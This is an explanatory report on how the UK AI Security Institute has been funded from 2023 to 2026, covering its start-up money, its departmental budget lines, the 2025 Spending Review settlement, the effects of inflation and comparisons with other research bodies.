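# Funding, compute and staff growth of the UK AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

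## The institute and how government money reaches it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests advanced AI systems and studies the risks they pose. Its staff examine leading models before and after release, checking, for instance, how far a model can assist with a cyber attack, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it could evade human control. They also publish Inspect, an open-source platform for running such tests, and brief policymakers in Britain and allied countries on their findings. The institute has been part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for most of its existence. DSIT (2026) said in its annual report for 2025-26 that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. AISI is not a regulator and has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026)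 point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee credited the institute's work so far to voluntary cooperation and access to talent.

Staff are one of the main costs. The AI Security Institute reports on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, with backgrounds in AI companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories, in addition to its policy, strategy and operations teams. AI companies want the same researchers and pay them more. The staff also need computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips, to run and test large models. The institute receives some of this compute in kind, through priority access to more than £1.5 billion of national computing facilities, which the government funds from other budgets. The institute also spends money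 on contracts with outside suppliers and on research grants. It reports that the grants total more than £15 million.

### Names and parent departments

The institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce later that year and the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government had created its parent department, DSIT, on 7 February 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute, saying in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work would stay the same. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when the Prime Minister divided DSIT's functions among other departments, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. The web page for the two directors'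 open letter of November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, still lists the institute under DSIT in its footer.

### A unit without its own vote

Under all these names, the institute has been a unit inside a government department. Its home page describes it as a directorate of DSIT, meaning a group of civil servants under a director. No Act of Parliament set it up, and DSIT (2026) does not include it among the separate bodies listed in its accounting officer system statement, which explains who answers to Parliament for the department's money.

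Unlike the institute, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which DSIT also funded, is a non-departmental public body. It therefore has an independent board and its own accounting officer, normally the chief executive, who is formally responsible to Parliament for its funds. In a department's core, that duty falls to the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. DSIT's breakdown of capital spending for 2026-27 has a separate line for ARIA's £220 million but none for the institute.

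Anyone tracing the institute's money therefore has to read the documents of its parent department, DSIT, in which the institute is a very small item. DSIT planned to spend about £16.1 billion within its main spending limits in 2026-27, and the institute's share was £60 million, or less than half a percent. Ministers' announcements and the institute's own statements help, but they do not always match the department's figures. The institute's website, for example, gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. That matches the 2025-26 figure in the plan DSIT (2025) published in October 2025, but the same plan gives £60 million for each of the next four years.

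### From the Spending Review to the annual report

Every few years the Treasury holds a Spending Review, which sets a limit on each department's spending for several years ahead, known as a departmental expenditure limit. HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* (2025) forbids departments to exceed it. Spending too volatile for a fixed limit, such as most welfare payments, is classed as annually managed expenditure, which matters little for a research unit. The review behind the institute's present funding, published in June 2025, set day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29 and investment budgets up to 2029-30.

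The department receives a single settlement and divides it internally. The Treasury gives the permanent secretary standing authority to commit money within agreed limits. The permanent secretary delegates this authority to directors general, who head the department's large groups. They delegate it to directors and deputy directors, the level at which a directorate such as AISI sits. New projects worth more than £40 million go to the department's investment committee, but very little within AISI's £60 million budget could reach that threshold.

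An allocation is the sum that DSIT plans to give one unit or body for one year. The £60 million for 2026-27 is a provisional allocation. DSIT wants to be able to move research money between years, take it from programmes that underspend and put more into those that do well, so it asked readers to treat its figures as a guide that "will not necessarily reconcile to outturn data".

Parliament still has to authorise the spending, through documents called Estimates. The financial year starts on 1 April, before MPs have considered the full plans, so a preliminary vote funds existing services for the first months. The UK government's *Vote on Account for 2026-27* (2026) did this for the current year. The Main Estimate, with the totals for the whole year, goes before Parliament in July.

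MPs vote on four spending totals for the department, two for day-to-day spending and two for investment, and on the cash it will need. They do not vote separately on the institute's funding. DSIT (2026), in the memorandum that accompanies its Main Estimate, explains how the totals divide into broad subheads. AI shares a subhead with broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection. The investment part of that subhead alone is £451.1 million for 2026-27. The institute's £60 million appears only near the end of the memorandum, in a table of research spending that DSIT supplies at the request of a Commons committee. DSIT notes that the table "does not represent a firm spending commitment".

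Budgets continue to change after Parliament votes on them. Ministers redeploy money that some programmes have not spent, and departments transfer money to one another. Towards the end of the financial year, the government asks Parliament to approve the revised totals in a Supplementary Estimate. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Estimates 2025-26* (2026) reached the Commons on 10 February 2026, seven weeks before the year ended. By then DSIT's investment budget was £14,486.3 million, about £180 million less than in its original Estimate. The institute's budget for 2025-26, however, seems to have risen from the £66 million planned in October 2025. In its 2026 memorandum, DSIT describes the next year's £60 million as a fall of £9 million from the final budget, which implies a final budget of £69 million.

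A department must return any cash it has not spent by 31 March, but the Treasury can agree to a "budget exchange" that carries the spending power into the following year. DSIT used one to move £34.3 million for rural mobile coverage from 2025-26 to 2026-27. Part of an apparent budget increase can therefore be the previous year's underspend.

Outturn is the amount the department actually spent, published after the year ends in its annual report and accounts. The 2025-26 report, published on 14 July 2026, includes an audited statement comparing outturn with the Estimate for the whole department. Investment spending was £14,353.9 million, £132.4 million below the limit, and a supercomputer project in the department's AI group accounted for £21.3 million of the gap. DSIT also breaks outturn down by main area of spending, with separate lines for the Met Office and the UK Space Agency but none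 for AISI, so a figure for the institute's own spending has to come from elsewhere. Outturn for 2026-27 is not yet available. If the department's successors keep to the usual timetable, they will publish it in the summer of 2027, two years after the Spending Review that set the limits.

DSIT drew up its Main Estimate for 2026-27 before the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, so the Estimate still includes the institute. When functions move between departments, the departments usually restate their past figures to match, as DSIT did after taking over government cyber security from the Cabinet Office in 2025. Later tables may therefore show the institute's spending under the Cabinet Office even for years when it was part of DSIT.

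### Resource, capital and why research counts as capital

Both Estimates and outturn separate resource from capital. Resource budgets pay for the current year's running costs, such as staff and corporate services, while capital budgets pay for assets whose value lasts beyond the year. The government's published allocations for AISI are research and development money, which counts as capital, even though a team of researchers looks like a running cost.

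The reason is that Britain's budgeting rules follow, where possible, the European System of Accounts 2010, a standard for national accounts, the statistics that measure the whole economy. The standard treats research as investment because the knowledge it produces remains useful, much as a bridge does. *Consistency of Treatment of R&D in the National Accounts*, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, explains that research spending under this standard adds to a country's capital stock. To bring budgets into line, HM Treasury proposed to place in capital budgets all research and development costs that meet the standard's criteria, a change it expected to affect about £8 billion of spending. HM Treasury's *Research and Development Costs* makes clear that the Treasury did not plan to change departments' financial accounts to match. The same research cost can therefore be capital in the budget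 and an ordinary expense in the accounts.

DSIT's Main Estimate for 2026-27 has £15.2 billion of capital and £0.9 billion of resource, and about £14.1 billion of the capital is for research and development. A "capital" figure for the institute therefore doesn't imply that it is constructing buildings. The £60 million research figure may not cover all of the institute's costs, since any office or administrative costs that the department charged to another budget would be additional.

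Spending can also move between the two kinds of budget. When the UK Space Agency merged into DSIT in April 2026, the pay of its corporate staff moved from capital to the administration budget, which is part of resource. In the same year DSIT switched £21.5 million for cloud computing from capital to resource. A capital line can therefore shrink without any loss of staff or computing power.

The Treasury's fiscal rules treat the two kinds of spending differently. The rules it confirmed in autumn 2024 require the current budget (broadly, tax receipts minus day-to-day spending) to be in surplus in 2029-30. New capital investment does not count towards that balance, although it adds to public debt. Research money is therefore under somewhat different pressure from money for, say, a department's press office.

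### Comparing one figure with another

Sums can be given in cash terms, as the stated amount, or in real terms, adjusted for inflation. HM Treasury (2026) gives consumer price inflation of 3.4% for 2025-26. If prices rise at that rate and a budget stays at £60 million, it buys what about £58 million bought a year earlier.

Staff numbers can be given as headcount, the number of people employed, or as full-time equivalent, which adjusts for the hours each person works. One researcher working five days a week and another working three make a headcount of 2 but a full-time equivalent of 1.6. The institute's figure of more than 100 covers only technical staff, meaning researchers and engineers, so its whole workforce is larger on either measure.

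Announcements cause the most confusion, because ministers tend to give a total for several years, while a budget covers one. For example, a hypothetical laboratory receives £40 million a year. A minister announces £200 million for it over four years, which the department divides into £35 million, £45 million, £55 million and £65 million. The average is £50 million a year, but in the first year the laboratory gets £5 million less than before. Keeping the budget at £40 million would have cost £160 million over the four years, so only £40 million of the £200 million is new. If the minister had promised an *additional* £200 million, on top of the existing budget, the laboratory would have £360 million over the four years, an average of £90 million a year.

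In October 2026 the Chancellor announced the institute's latest award, "an additional £120 million investment", in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not specify in the announcement how many years this money covers, although it did specify £10 million per year for another item in the package, research into how AI will change jobs.

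## The £100 million start-up allocation of 2023

On 24 April 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that are trained on very large amounts of data and can be used for many tasks. The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, described the money as "initial start-up funding", which suggested that more might follow. However, ministers promised no further sum and did not state how long the £100 million should last.

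Ministers wanted the Taskforce to help Britain build and adopt foundation models as well as make them safe. They planned to invest the money in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", partly to create openings for British innovation, and expected the first pilots in public services within six months. Their examples were quicker diagnosis in hospitals and less routine work for teachers. But Donelan called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop in this field, arguing that people and businesses would not adopt systems they did not trust.

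The government modelled the new taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. Like that unit, it was to combine officials with industry experts, under an expert chair who would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. It was also to advise on how to use about £900 million, separate from the £100 million, that the March 2023 Budget had set aside for computing.

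### The turn towards safety research

On 18 June 2023 the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair. Hogarth was a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, and he had recently argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to build "God-like" AI. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research would be a key focus in the coming months, ahead of a global AI safety summit that Britain was to host later that year. Ministers still spoke of building British capability, but the announcement no longer mentioned procurement or the public service pilots.

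Hogarth used Twitter to recruit specialists and safety researchers, writing, "We have £100m to spend on AI safety". Eight weeks earlier, ministers had described the same £100 million as money for infrastructure and procurement.

By September the Taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, after the most advanced, or "frontier", models. On 12 September Hogarth explained its priorities to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in a hearing published as *Large language models* (2023). He said his core objective was "state capacity", meaning enough expertise inside government to test the models, so that companies were not left "marking their own homework". Baroness Harding, a committee member, asked whether this meant reducing risks rather than creating opportunities for Britain. Hogarth denied it and called it "a sequencing challenge". He had put national security first,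 especially the danger that models might help people carry out cyber or biological attacks, and expected to turn to the opportunities once the government had a grip on those risks.

Some work on public services did take place. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, told the same hearing that he had chaired a group for DSIT that fed ideas to the Taskforce. Some of those ideas involved working closely with staff at call centres that handle the public's dealings with government.

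The Taskforce never reached the second stage of Hogarth's sequence. When it became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it kept only safety research and model testing. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), in *Civil Service World*, reported that finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities stayed with DSIT as policy work. DSIT's paper on the change, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), did not state whether any of the £100 million stayed with those two functions.

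In February 2024 Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, told Donelan that the £100 million had begun as a way of "seizing the opportunity" but that by the autumn the talk was much more about safety. Donelan disagreed. She said the government had changed its approach "slightly in terms of the machinery of government" and valued the opportunities as much as before (Communications and Digital Committee, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). She pointed to a new AI incubator, run from the Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street, which was working on AI in public services. Stowell's description better fits what happened to the Taskforce, since another part of government had taken over the work that ministers put first in April, though Donelan's reply may be a fair defence of the government's policy as a whole.

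### Where the money came from

Ministers did not say what period the £100 million covered, but later documents suggest that it was two financial years, 2023-24 and 2024-25. In November 2023 DSIT referred to "the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding" as a settled amount, and the department's plans for 2024-25 included money to support the April 2023 announcement. Those two years were the last covered by the 2021 Spending Review, so ministers could allocate money for them without waiting for the next review. DSIT did not publish a yearly split in either document.

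The Treasury set the 2021 Spending Review budgets before DSIT or the Taskforce existed, so the Taskforce's money had to come from elsewhere. Some came from other departments. In the memorandum accompanying its Main Estimate for 2024-25, DSIT (2024) listed "transfers from other government departments" in support of the April announcement among the changes to its funding since that review.

HM Treasury's *Central Government Supply Estimates 2023-24* (2024) records one such transfer. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport gave DSIT £500,000 for the Taskforce through a "budget cover transfer", which lowers one department's spending limit and raises another's by the same amount. DSIT transferred £562,000 to the culture department that year for help with the summit, so the culture department received more than it gave.

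DSIT reported that contributions to the institute from several departments were £6.5 million higher in the 2024-25 Estimate than in the final budget for 2023-24, so the contributions planned for 2024-25 must have been at least £6.5 million. With the culture department's £500,000 from the year before, other departments supplied at least £7 million over the two years. DSIT gave no total, so the real sum could be much larger.

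The £100 million was new money for the Taskforce, which had no earlier budget. For the government as a whole, at least part of it was a reallocation, since a transfer between departments leaves total public spending unchanged. It is unclear how much of the rest came from the Treasury's reserves and how much from DSIT's own research budget. DSIT's totals do little to settle this, because its capital spending limit fell by about £472 million during 2023-24, nearly five times the Taskforce's whole allocation.

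The £100 million is also easy to confuse with other sums of the same size. Ministers launched the £100 million BridgeAI programme, for industries that made little use of AI, in the same month as the Taskforce. A written ministerial answer, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, mentions both and describes the Taskforce's money as funding to put Britain at the forefront of AI safety research. Donelan told the Lords committee about another £100 million for AI in healthcare.

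### Authority to spend it

In June 2023 the UK government promised the Taskforce the same "delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, so that Hogarth and his staff could make decisions quickly. Ministers did not state in the announcement how much the Taskforce could commit without asking the Treasury or a more senior official, so it is unclear how much more freedom it had than an ordinary DSIT unit. Hogarth was an unpaid, part-time chair, and DSIT's permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, remained formally responsible for the money.

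Hogarth had invested in AI companies, which raised the question of conflicts of interest because he was an outside chair with a say over public money. Munby described the safeguards to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2023, in a hearing published as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). She said that she had gone through "every single line of his portfolio" with him, and that he had agreed to sell all holdings related to the Taskforce's work at their value on the date of his appointment. She added that he could not profit from anything he learned or did as chair. DSIT did not publish a list of the holdings. When an MP suggested that the committee would just have to take the department's word for it, Munby answered that this was how the process usually worked.

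### Spending in 2023-24

Hogarth's evidence to the Lords in September 2023 is the clearest account of how the Taskforce used the money in its first months. He said he was spending it "primarily on recruiting expert AI researchers into government". Harding replied that such researchers were expensive but that £100 million would buy "quite a lot of them". Hogarth was 11 weeks into the job, had ten of these researchers, and was competing with companies that offered ten times the pay.

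If ten researchers had each cost £200,000 a year, an illustrative figure, the annual bill would have been £2 million, or 2% of the allocation. Stowell asked Hogarth whether the £100 million would all go on salaries. He answered that he was "just telling you what we have spent it on so far", and did not give a breakdown of the rest.

The Taskforce also worked with outside organisations and may have spent some of the money on this work. *First progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, by the trade association techUK, named nine of the first partners, including the research organisation RAND, the British AI company Faculty, the security firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities. Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, listed 11 partners working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by models. He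 also reported that the research team had tripled in size. A partnership need not involve payment, so the number of partners is a poor guide to spending.

The Taskforce also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up the Isambard-AI supercomputer, which had its own funding, so its cost does not count against the £100 million.

None of this gives a total for 2023-24. In its memorandum for the following year, DSIT compared the two years' budgets under broad headings and grouped the Taskforce with digital, broadcasting and media programmes. A freedom of information release, DSIT's *Cost of the AI Safety Summit* (2024), covers only the two-day summit of November 2023. How much of the £100 million was left when the financial year ended on 31 March 2024 is therefore uncertain. The slow start makes a large remainder plausible, but recruitment sped up during the autumn, and a few large contracts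 could have quickly reduced it.

### The pledge of November 2023

The April announcement had left the Taskforce's future open. In the November paper that turned it into the AI Safety Institute, DSIT called the institute "a new institution established for the long-term". The department promised to fund the institute every year until the end of the decade at the Taskforce's 2024-25 level, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds".

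DSIT did not give a figure for 2024-25 funding, so readers of the paper could not work out how much money it was promising. The 2024-25 financial year had not yet begun, and a cut to that year's budget would have lowered the amount for every later year. The wording also made no allowance for inflation. If prices rose by 2% a year, a budget fixed in cash terms would buy about 9% less in 2029-30 than in 2024-25. Pay and computing needs in the field were rising much faster than 2% a year.

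The funding depended on the institute showing that it still needed the money, but DSIT did not state who would judge this, how often or by what test. A minister who wanted to reduce the budget could therefore have done so without breaking the promise, by finding that the need had fallen.

The money was to come from the government's research and development budget, which was due to reach £20 billion in 2024-25. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Sunak committed to invest in the safe development of AI for the rest of the decade as part of record spending on research. The institute would therefore have to share that budget with universities, the space programme and the rest of British science.

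The pledge did not bind later governments. DSIT made it in a command paper, a document that ministers present to Parliament, usually to explain their policy. A command paper is not a law and does not replace Parliament's yearly vote on spending. The Spending Review also ended in March 2025, so the pledge covered about five years for which no department yet had a budget. Labour replaced Sunak's government in July 2024, before any of those years began.

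The public promise of funding to 2030, though conditional, probably helped Hogarth recruit. He was asking people to leave well-paid jobs for a body with start-up money and no stated lifespan.

### The claim to lead the world in funding

In the same paper, DSIT said that with the initial £100 million Britain was "providing more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". Donelan repeated the claim several times in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2023. Neither she nor the paper gave another country's figure for comparison.

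The claim was very probably true if it referred to state bodies set up to test advanced AI. Britain already had a funded research team at work, and few other governments had anything comparable. The United States announced its own institute in the same week as the November summit, and Japan announced similar plans. Donelan told MPs that officials in Brussels expected the European Union's AI Office to take two to three years to become fully functional.

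For AI safety in general, the claim is much harder to judge. When ministers announced the £100 million, only part of it was for safety, and they never published how much went to adoption and procurement. They also did not state the period it covered, so it is hard to compare with another country's annual budget. The comparison also depends on what counts as safety. Lawrence told the Lords committee that the United States had given the security side of the subject to a task force in its defence department, and a comparison limited to civilian institutes would exclude such work.

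At the hearing in September 2023, Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI said that since the Taskforce's creation France had directed €40 million to open-source AI and €500 million to innovation in language models. Together those sums were several times larger than the British one, but they paid for AI development, so they do not disprove DSIT's claim about safety. They are closer to what Sunak and Donelan planned in April, when the Taskforce was to build foundation models and bring them into public services, and £100 million did not put Britain ahead in that kind of spending.

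## Annual budgets and the 2025 Spending Review settlement

The £100 million of start-up money probably had to last until March 2025. Since then the institute has had its own line in DSIT's research and development budget, which makes its funding much easier to follow. In April 2025 DSIT (2025) allocated it £66 million for 2025-26, and in February 2026 DSIT revised this to £69.0 million. The Spending Review settlement of June 2025 included £240 million for the four years from 2026-27. In October 2025 DSIT (2025) published plans that split this equally into £60 million a year. DSIT used the same figure for 2026-27 in its Main Estimate memorandum of May 2026. The table gives the figures in cash terms and excludes the extra £120 million that the Chancellor announced in October 2026.

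| Financial year | Allocation (£ million) | Outturn (£ million) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | No public figure | None under the institute's name | DSIT, February 2026 |
| 2025-26 | 66, later 69.0 | No separate figure | DSIT, April 2025; DSIT, February 2026 |
| 2026-27 | 60 | Not yet available | DSIT, October 2025; DSIT, May 2026 |
| 2027-28 | 60 | Not yet available | DSIT, October 2025 |
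| 2028-29 | 60 | Not yet available | DSIT, October 2025 |
| 2029-30 | 60 | Not yet available | DSIT, October 2025 |

### The missing figure for 2024-25

In the February 2026 memorandum, DSIT compared each body's research budget for 2025-26 with its outturn for the year before. It recorded no spending for the institute in 2024-25, explaining that AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26". The organisation had in fact existed since November 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute, but DSIT may have meant that AISI became a separate budget line in April 2025. The table shows the institute's research spending rising by 100% in one year, which reflects a change in bookkeeping.

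The institute's 2024-25 spending is presumably included in one of the other lines in the table, because those lines add up to DSIT's whole research outturn for that year, about £12.7 billion. The most likely line is "other DSIT programmes", about £624 million, which DSIT does not break down.

Two smaller entries confirm that the institute had a budget that year, but neither includes a total. One is the £6.5 million increase in contributions from other departments. The other is in the memorandum for the 2024-25 Supplementary Estimate, where DSIT (2025) moved £4.9 million for the institute from administration to capital "to re-align cost classification".

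The figure of about £50 million often given for 2024-25 is best treated as a two-year average, since it comes from dividing £100 million equally between two years. The Taskforce probably spent less in the first year than in the second, because it had only ten expert researchers almost halfway through its first financial year. If it had spent £30 million by March 2024, for example, and DSIT had let it keep the rest, it would have had £70 million for 2024-25. However, a department has no automatic right to keep unspent money, so a lower figure is also possible.

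### From £66 million to £60 million

The £66 million was a one-year budget because the Treasury had not yet settled departments' budgets beyond March 2026. The Spending Review set the institute's funding for a much longer period. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) describes the October plans as the first multi-year research budget since 2022 and welcomes the greater security and ability to plan.

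Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that DSIT's settlement included £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's January 2025 programme for developing and using AI. The institute's £240 million was 12% of this sum. The settlement also funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers, and provided up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit.

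The settlement gave the AI Security Institute £240 million over four years, an average of £60 million a year, which is about 9% less than its existing £66 million. Holding the budget flat in cash terms would have cost £264 million, £24 million more than the settlement provided. DSIT nonetheless presented the money as an increase when it published its yearly figures in October. Its *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* listed "£240 million for the AI Security Institute" alongside the sums for other bodies, at a time when research funding as a whole was rising.

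The cut to £60 million is larger, at 13%, when measured from the final 2025-26 budget of £69.0 million. It is the steepest percentage fall of any line in the research table that DSIT published in May 2026. The Met Office's budget had the next steepest fall, 10.2%, mainly because of the timing of supercomputer payments and higher loan repayments. DSIT's total research budget rose by 3.5%.

DSIT has given little explanation for the cut. In a footnote to the October plans, it wrote that the institute's funding reflected "planned activity to maintain current operations". In May 2026 it added only that the decrease was in line with the Spending Review settlement, and did not explain why the settlement was lower. It is hard to see how a smaller budget would maintain the same operations for four years. Perhaps the 2025-26 budget included one-off costs, or DSIT expected the institute to find savings.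 DSIT has not published enough detail to show whether either is true.

The reason for the earlier increase, from £66 million to £69.0 million, is also unclear, because DSIT explained only changes of more than 10% and this one was 4.5%. The extra £3 million may have come from another department or from DSIT programmes that could not spend all their money. Either way, the increase shows that DSIT can raise the institute's budget above its allocation during the year without announcing it.

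### What £60 million will buy in 2029-30

The £60 million has no allowance for inflation, so its value falls every year. To express the 2029-30 allocation in 2025-26 prices, one divides it by four years of price rises. The answer depends on which rate of inflation one assumes. The Bank of England's target for consumer prices is 2% a year, and official forecasts usually have inflation returning to about that rate within a few years. At 2%, the sum is:

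£60 million ÷ 1.02⁴ = £55.4 million

That is 16% less than the original £66 million and 20% less than the final £69.0 million. A 2% inflation rate may be too low, since consumer prices rose by 3.4% in 2025-26. If they kept rising at that rate, the 2029-30 allocation would be worth £52.5 million in 2025-26 prices, or 20% less than £66 million. The government normally adjusts its spending for inflation with the GDP deflator, a broader measure of prices, which would change these results somewhat but would still show a cut.

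At 2% inflation, the gap between £66 million and £55.4 million is £10.6 million a year, enough to pay for 53 researchers at an illustrative £200,000 each. The institute could cut other spending first, such as contracts or grants. Maintaining the purchasing power of £66 million for all four years would have cost about £277 million, £37 million more than the settlement.

These figures may understate the financial pressure on the institute, because pay in its field is rising faster than consumer prices. However, higher chip prices would not necessarily use up the £60 million, since other budgets pay for much of the institute's computing.

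In November 2023 the government pledged to continue the 2024-25 level of funding for the rest of the decade. The settlement runs to March 2030, which is long enough to meet the pledge, but nobody outside government can tell whether the amount is enough without the missing 2024-25 budget figure. If that budget was £50 million, the settlement's £60 million a year exceeds the pledge. Even in 2029-30, after five years of 2% inflation, it would be worth about £54 million in 2024-25 prices. If the budget was £70 million, the settlement is 14% below the pledge before any inflation.

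### Other research bodies

DSIT listed the institute in a table with eight other organisations and programmes. The next table compares the original 2025-26 allocations with those for 2029-30. The last column is again based on inflation of 2% a year.

| Organisation or programme | 2025-26 (£ million) | 2029-30 (£ million) | Change in cash | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | 184 | 400 | +117% | +101% |
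| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | 8,811 | 9,986 | +13% | +5% |
| Office for Life Sciences | 129 | 146 | +13% | +5% |
| Met Office | 310 | 347 | +12% | +3% |
| National Measurement System | 130 | 145 | +12% | +3% |
| National Academies | 217 | 235 | +8% | 0% |
| UK Space Agency | 668 | 720 | +8% | 0% |
| AI Security Institute | 66 | 60 | −9% | −16% |
| Contribution to EU programmes | 2,736 | 2,200 | −20% | −26% |

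The institute is the only organisation in the table that DSIT planned to give less money in 2029-30 than in 2025-26. The only other line that falls is the contribution to EU programmes, which covers Britain's payments towards schemes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund. It falls mainly because a temporary guarantee for British researchers is ending and a correction mechanism is expected to reduce Britain's payments.

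ARIA, which funds ambitious and high-risk research, gained by far the most. It receives £1.22 billion over the four years, about five times as much as AISI. DSIT promised to look for opportunities to raise ARIA's allocation if new investments arose, but made no similar promise to AISI. ARIA was still growing from a small base, having spent only about £31 million on research in 2024-25.

The table overstates the growth in the budget of UKRI, the national research funder, because the original 2025-26 figure leaves out some of the programmes that DSIT hands to UKRI to run. By February 2026, UKRI's 2025-26 budget was £9,221 million, according to DSIT. From that figure, the budget grows by about 8% by 2029-30, almost exactly matching four years of 2% inflation.

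The Met Office's allocation rises and falls with the payments for its supercomputer. It jumps to £456 million in 2027-28, when a large payment is due, and returns to £337 million the year after. The Office for Life Sciences' allocation also peaks in 2027-28, at £286 million, while Our Future Health, a large health study, completes its recruitment. The institute's allocation stays at £60 million a year for all four years, which suggests that DSIT planned no particular expansion or large purchase for it.

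DSIT's capital spending under the budget heading that covers AI, broadband and telecoms is due to rise from £238.3 million in 2025-26 to £451.1 million in 2026-27. DSIT attributed most of the increase to the AI Research Resource and the Sovereign AI Unit. If all of the institute's research money falls under this heading, as the money it received from other departments did in 2024-25, the institute's share of this capital spending drops from about 29% to 13%.

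UKRI's spending on AI research is also rising quickly. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* gives £143 million for 2026-27 and £397 million for 2029-30. The institute's budget is therefore equivalent to 42% of UKRI's AI research budget in the first year and 15% in the last. Some of the new money will help AISI indirectly, since it has priority access to the expanded supercomputers. But ministers put the growth into computing, companies and university research, and held the budget for government testing flat.

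### Money outside the research budget

The institute probably has some money besides its £60 million for research. Part of its budget counted as administration until DSIT moved £4.9 million from administration to capital in 2024-25. Those costs presumably then counted as research or other investment.

In the same year, DSIT moved £16.2 million the other way, from programme spending to administration, under a "long running agreement" about the budgets of the institute and the National Cyber Security Programme. It did not say how much belonged to each. Elsewhere in the memorandum, DSIT linked the sum to the cyber programme alone, so the institute's share may have been small.

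For later years, DSIT has published no separate figure for the institute's administration costs. The department's administration budget of £410.7 million for 2026-27 pays for functions such as finance, human resources and offices, and DSIT did not divide it among its directorates. The budget probably includes some of the institute's support costs, but outsiders cannot calculate how much.

In June 2026, more than two months into the new financial year, the AI Security Institute's website still advertised "£66m in funding per financial year", rather than the £60 million it had for research. The higher figure would be correct if AISI also had £6 million for administration, which is possible.

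A simpler explanation is that nobody had updated the page. £66 million is exactly what DSIT published in April 2025 as the institute's research allocation for that year, excluding administration money. The other explanation would require the new total to match the old research figure by coincidence. For 2026-27, £60 million is the better figure because it comes from the department that set the budget and DSIT repeated it in May 2026.

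### Why the plans will not match the outturn

DSIT offered its October plans only as a guide so that it could move research money around. Its spending can also differ from its plans. In 2024-25, the department spent £735.5 million less than its Estimate, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025).

Much of the gap between planned and actual spending can come from volatile items that have little to do with research. In 2025-26, for instance, DSIT spent £862.5 million less than planned, but about three quarters of the shortfall was in annually managed expenditure, including a £315 million underspend on a budget for foreign exchange losses and gains. Its investment spending, which includes nearly all the research money, was within 1% of the Estimate.

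The match is close partly because DSIT revises its budgets before the year ends. The investment budget for 2024-25 began at £13,846.8 million, and by the Supplementary Estimate DSIT had reduced it by £579.8 million. The final comparison with outturn uses the lower figure, so it leaves out most of the change since the start of the year.

Spending by individual bodies can differ from plans by much more. ARIA had a budget of £260 million in the Main Estimate for 2024-25. Its programmes cost less than expected that year, so DSIT returned £220 million to the Treasury, and ARIA's research spending came to about £31 million. The Met Office was due to pay £95 million for its supercomputer in the same year, but the payment moved to 2025-26 and raised that year's budget.

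Transfers can have a similar effect. The Office for Life Sciences had an allocation of £129 million for 2025-26, but only £22.3 million remained by February 2026. DSIT had moved £43.1 million to the health department and the Scottish and Welsh governments, and had given most of the rest to UKRI to manage. The work continued under other names in the accounts, so the gap between the original allocation and the outturn does not mean that the government abandoned most of the programme.

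The institute's budget could change in any of these ways. If it recruited more slowly than planned, it would spend less on salaries, and DSIT could move the difference elsewhere or ask the Treasury to carry it into the next year. AISI's budget would rise if another department paid it for a project. Its planned budget can also be increased, as it was by £3 million in 2025-26. In October 2025, DSIT still had research money to allocate. Its plans covered £55.4 billion of a £58.5 billion budget, although it was already working out the details of programmes for the rest.

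The National Audit Office reported that DSIT had committed £21.7 billion, or 34% of its allocation from 2025-26 to 2028-29, to long-term contracts it could not cancel. Any sudden saving has to come from the rest of its budget. A research unit's unfilled posts and unsigned grants are easier to cut than a supercomputer contract, so the institute's flat allocation does not guarantee it £60 million every year.

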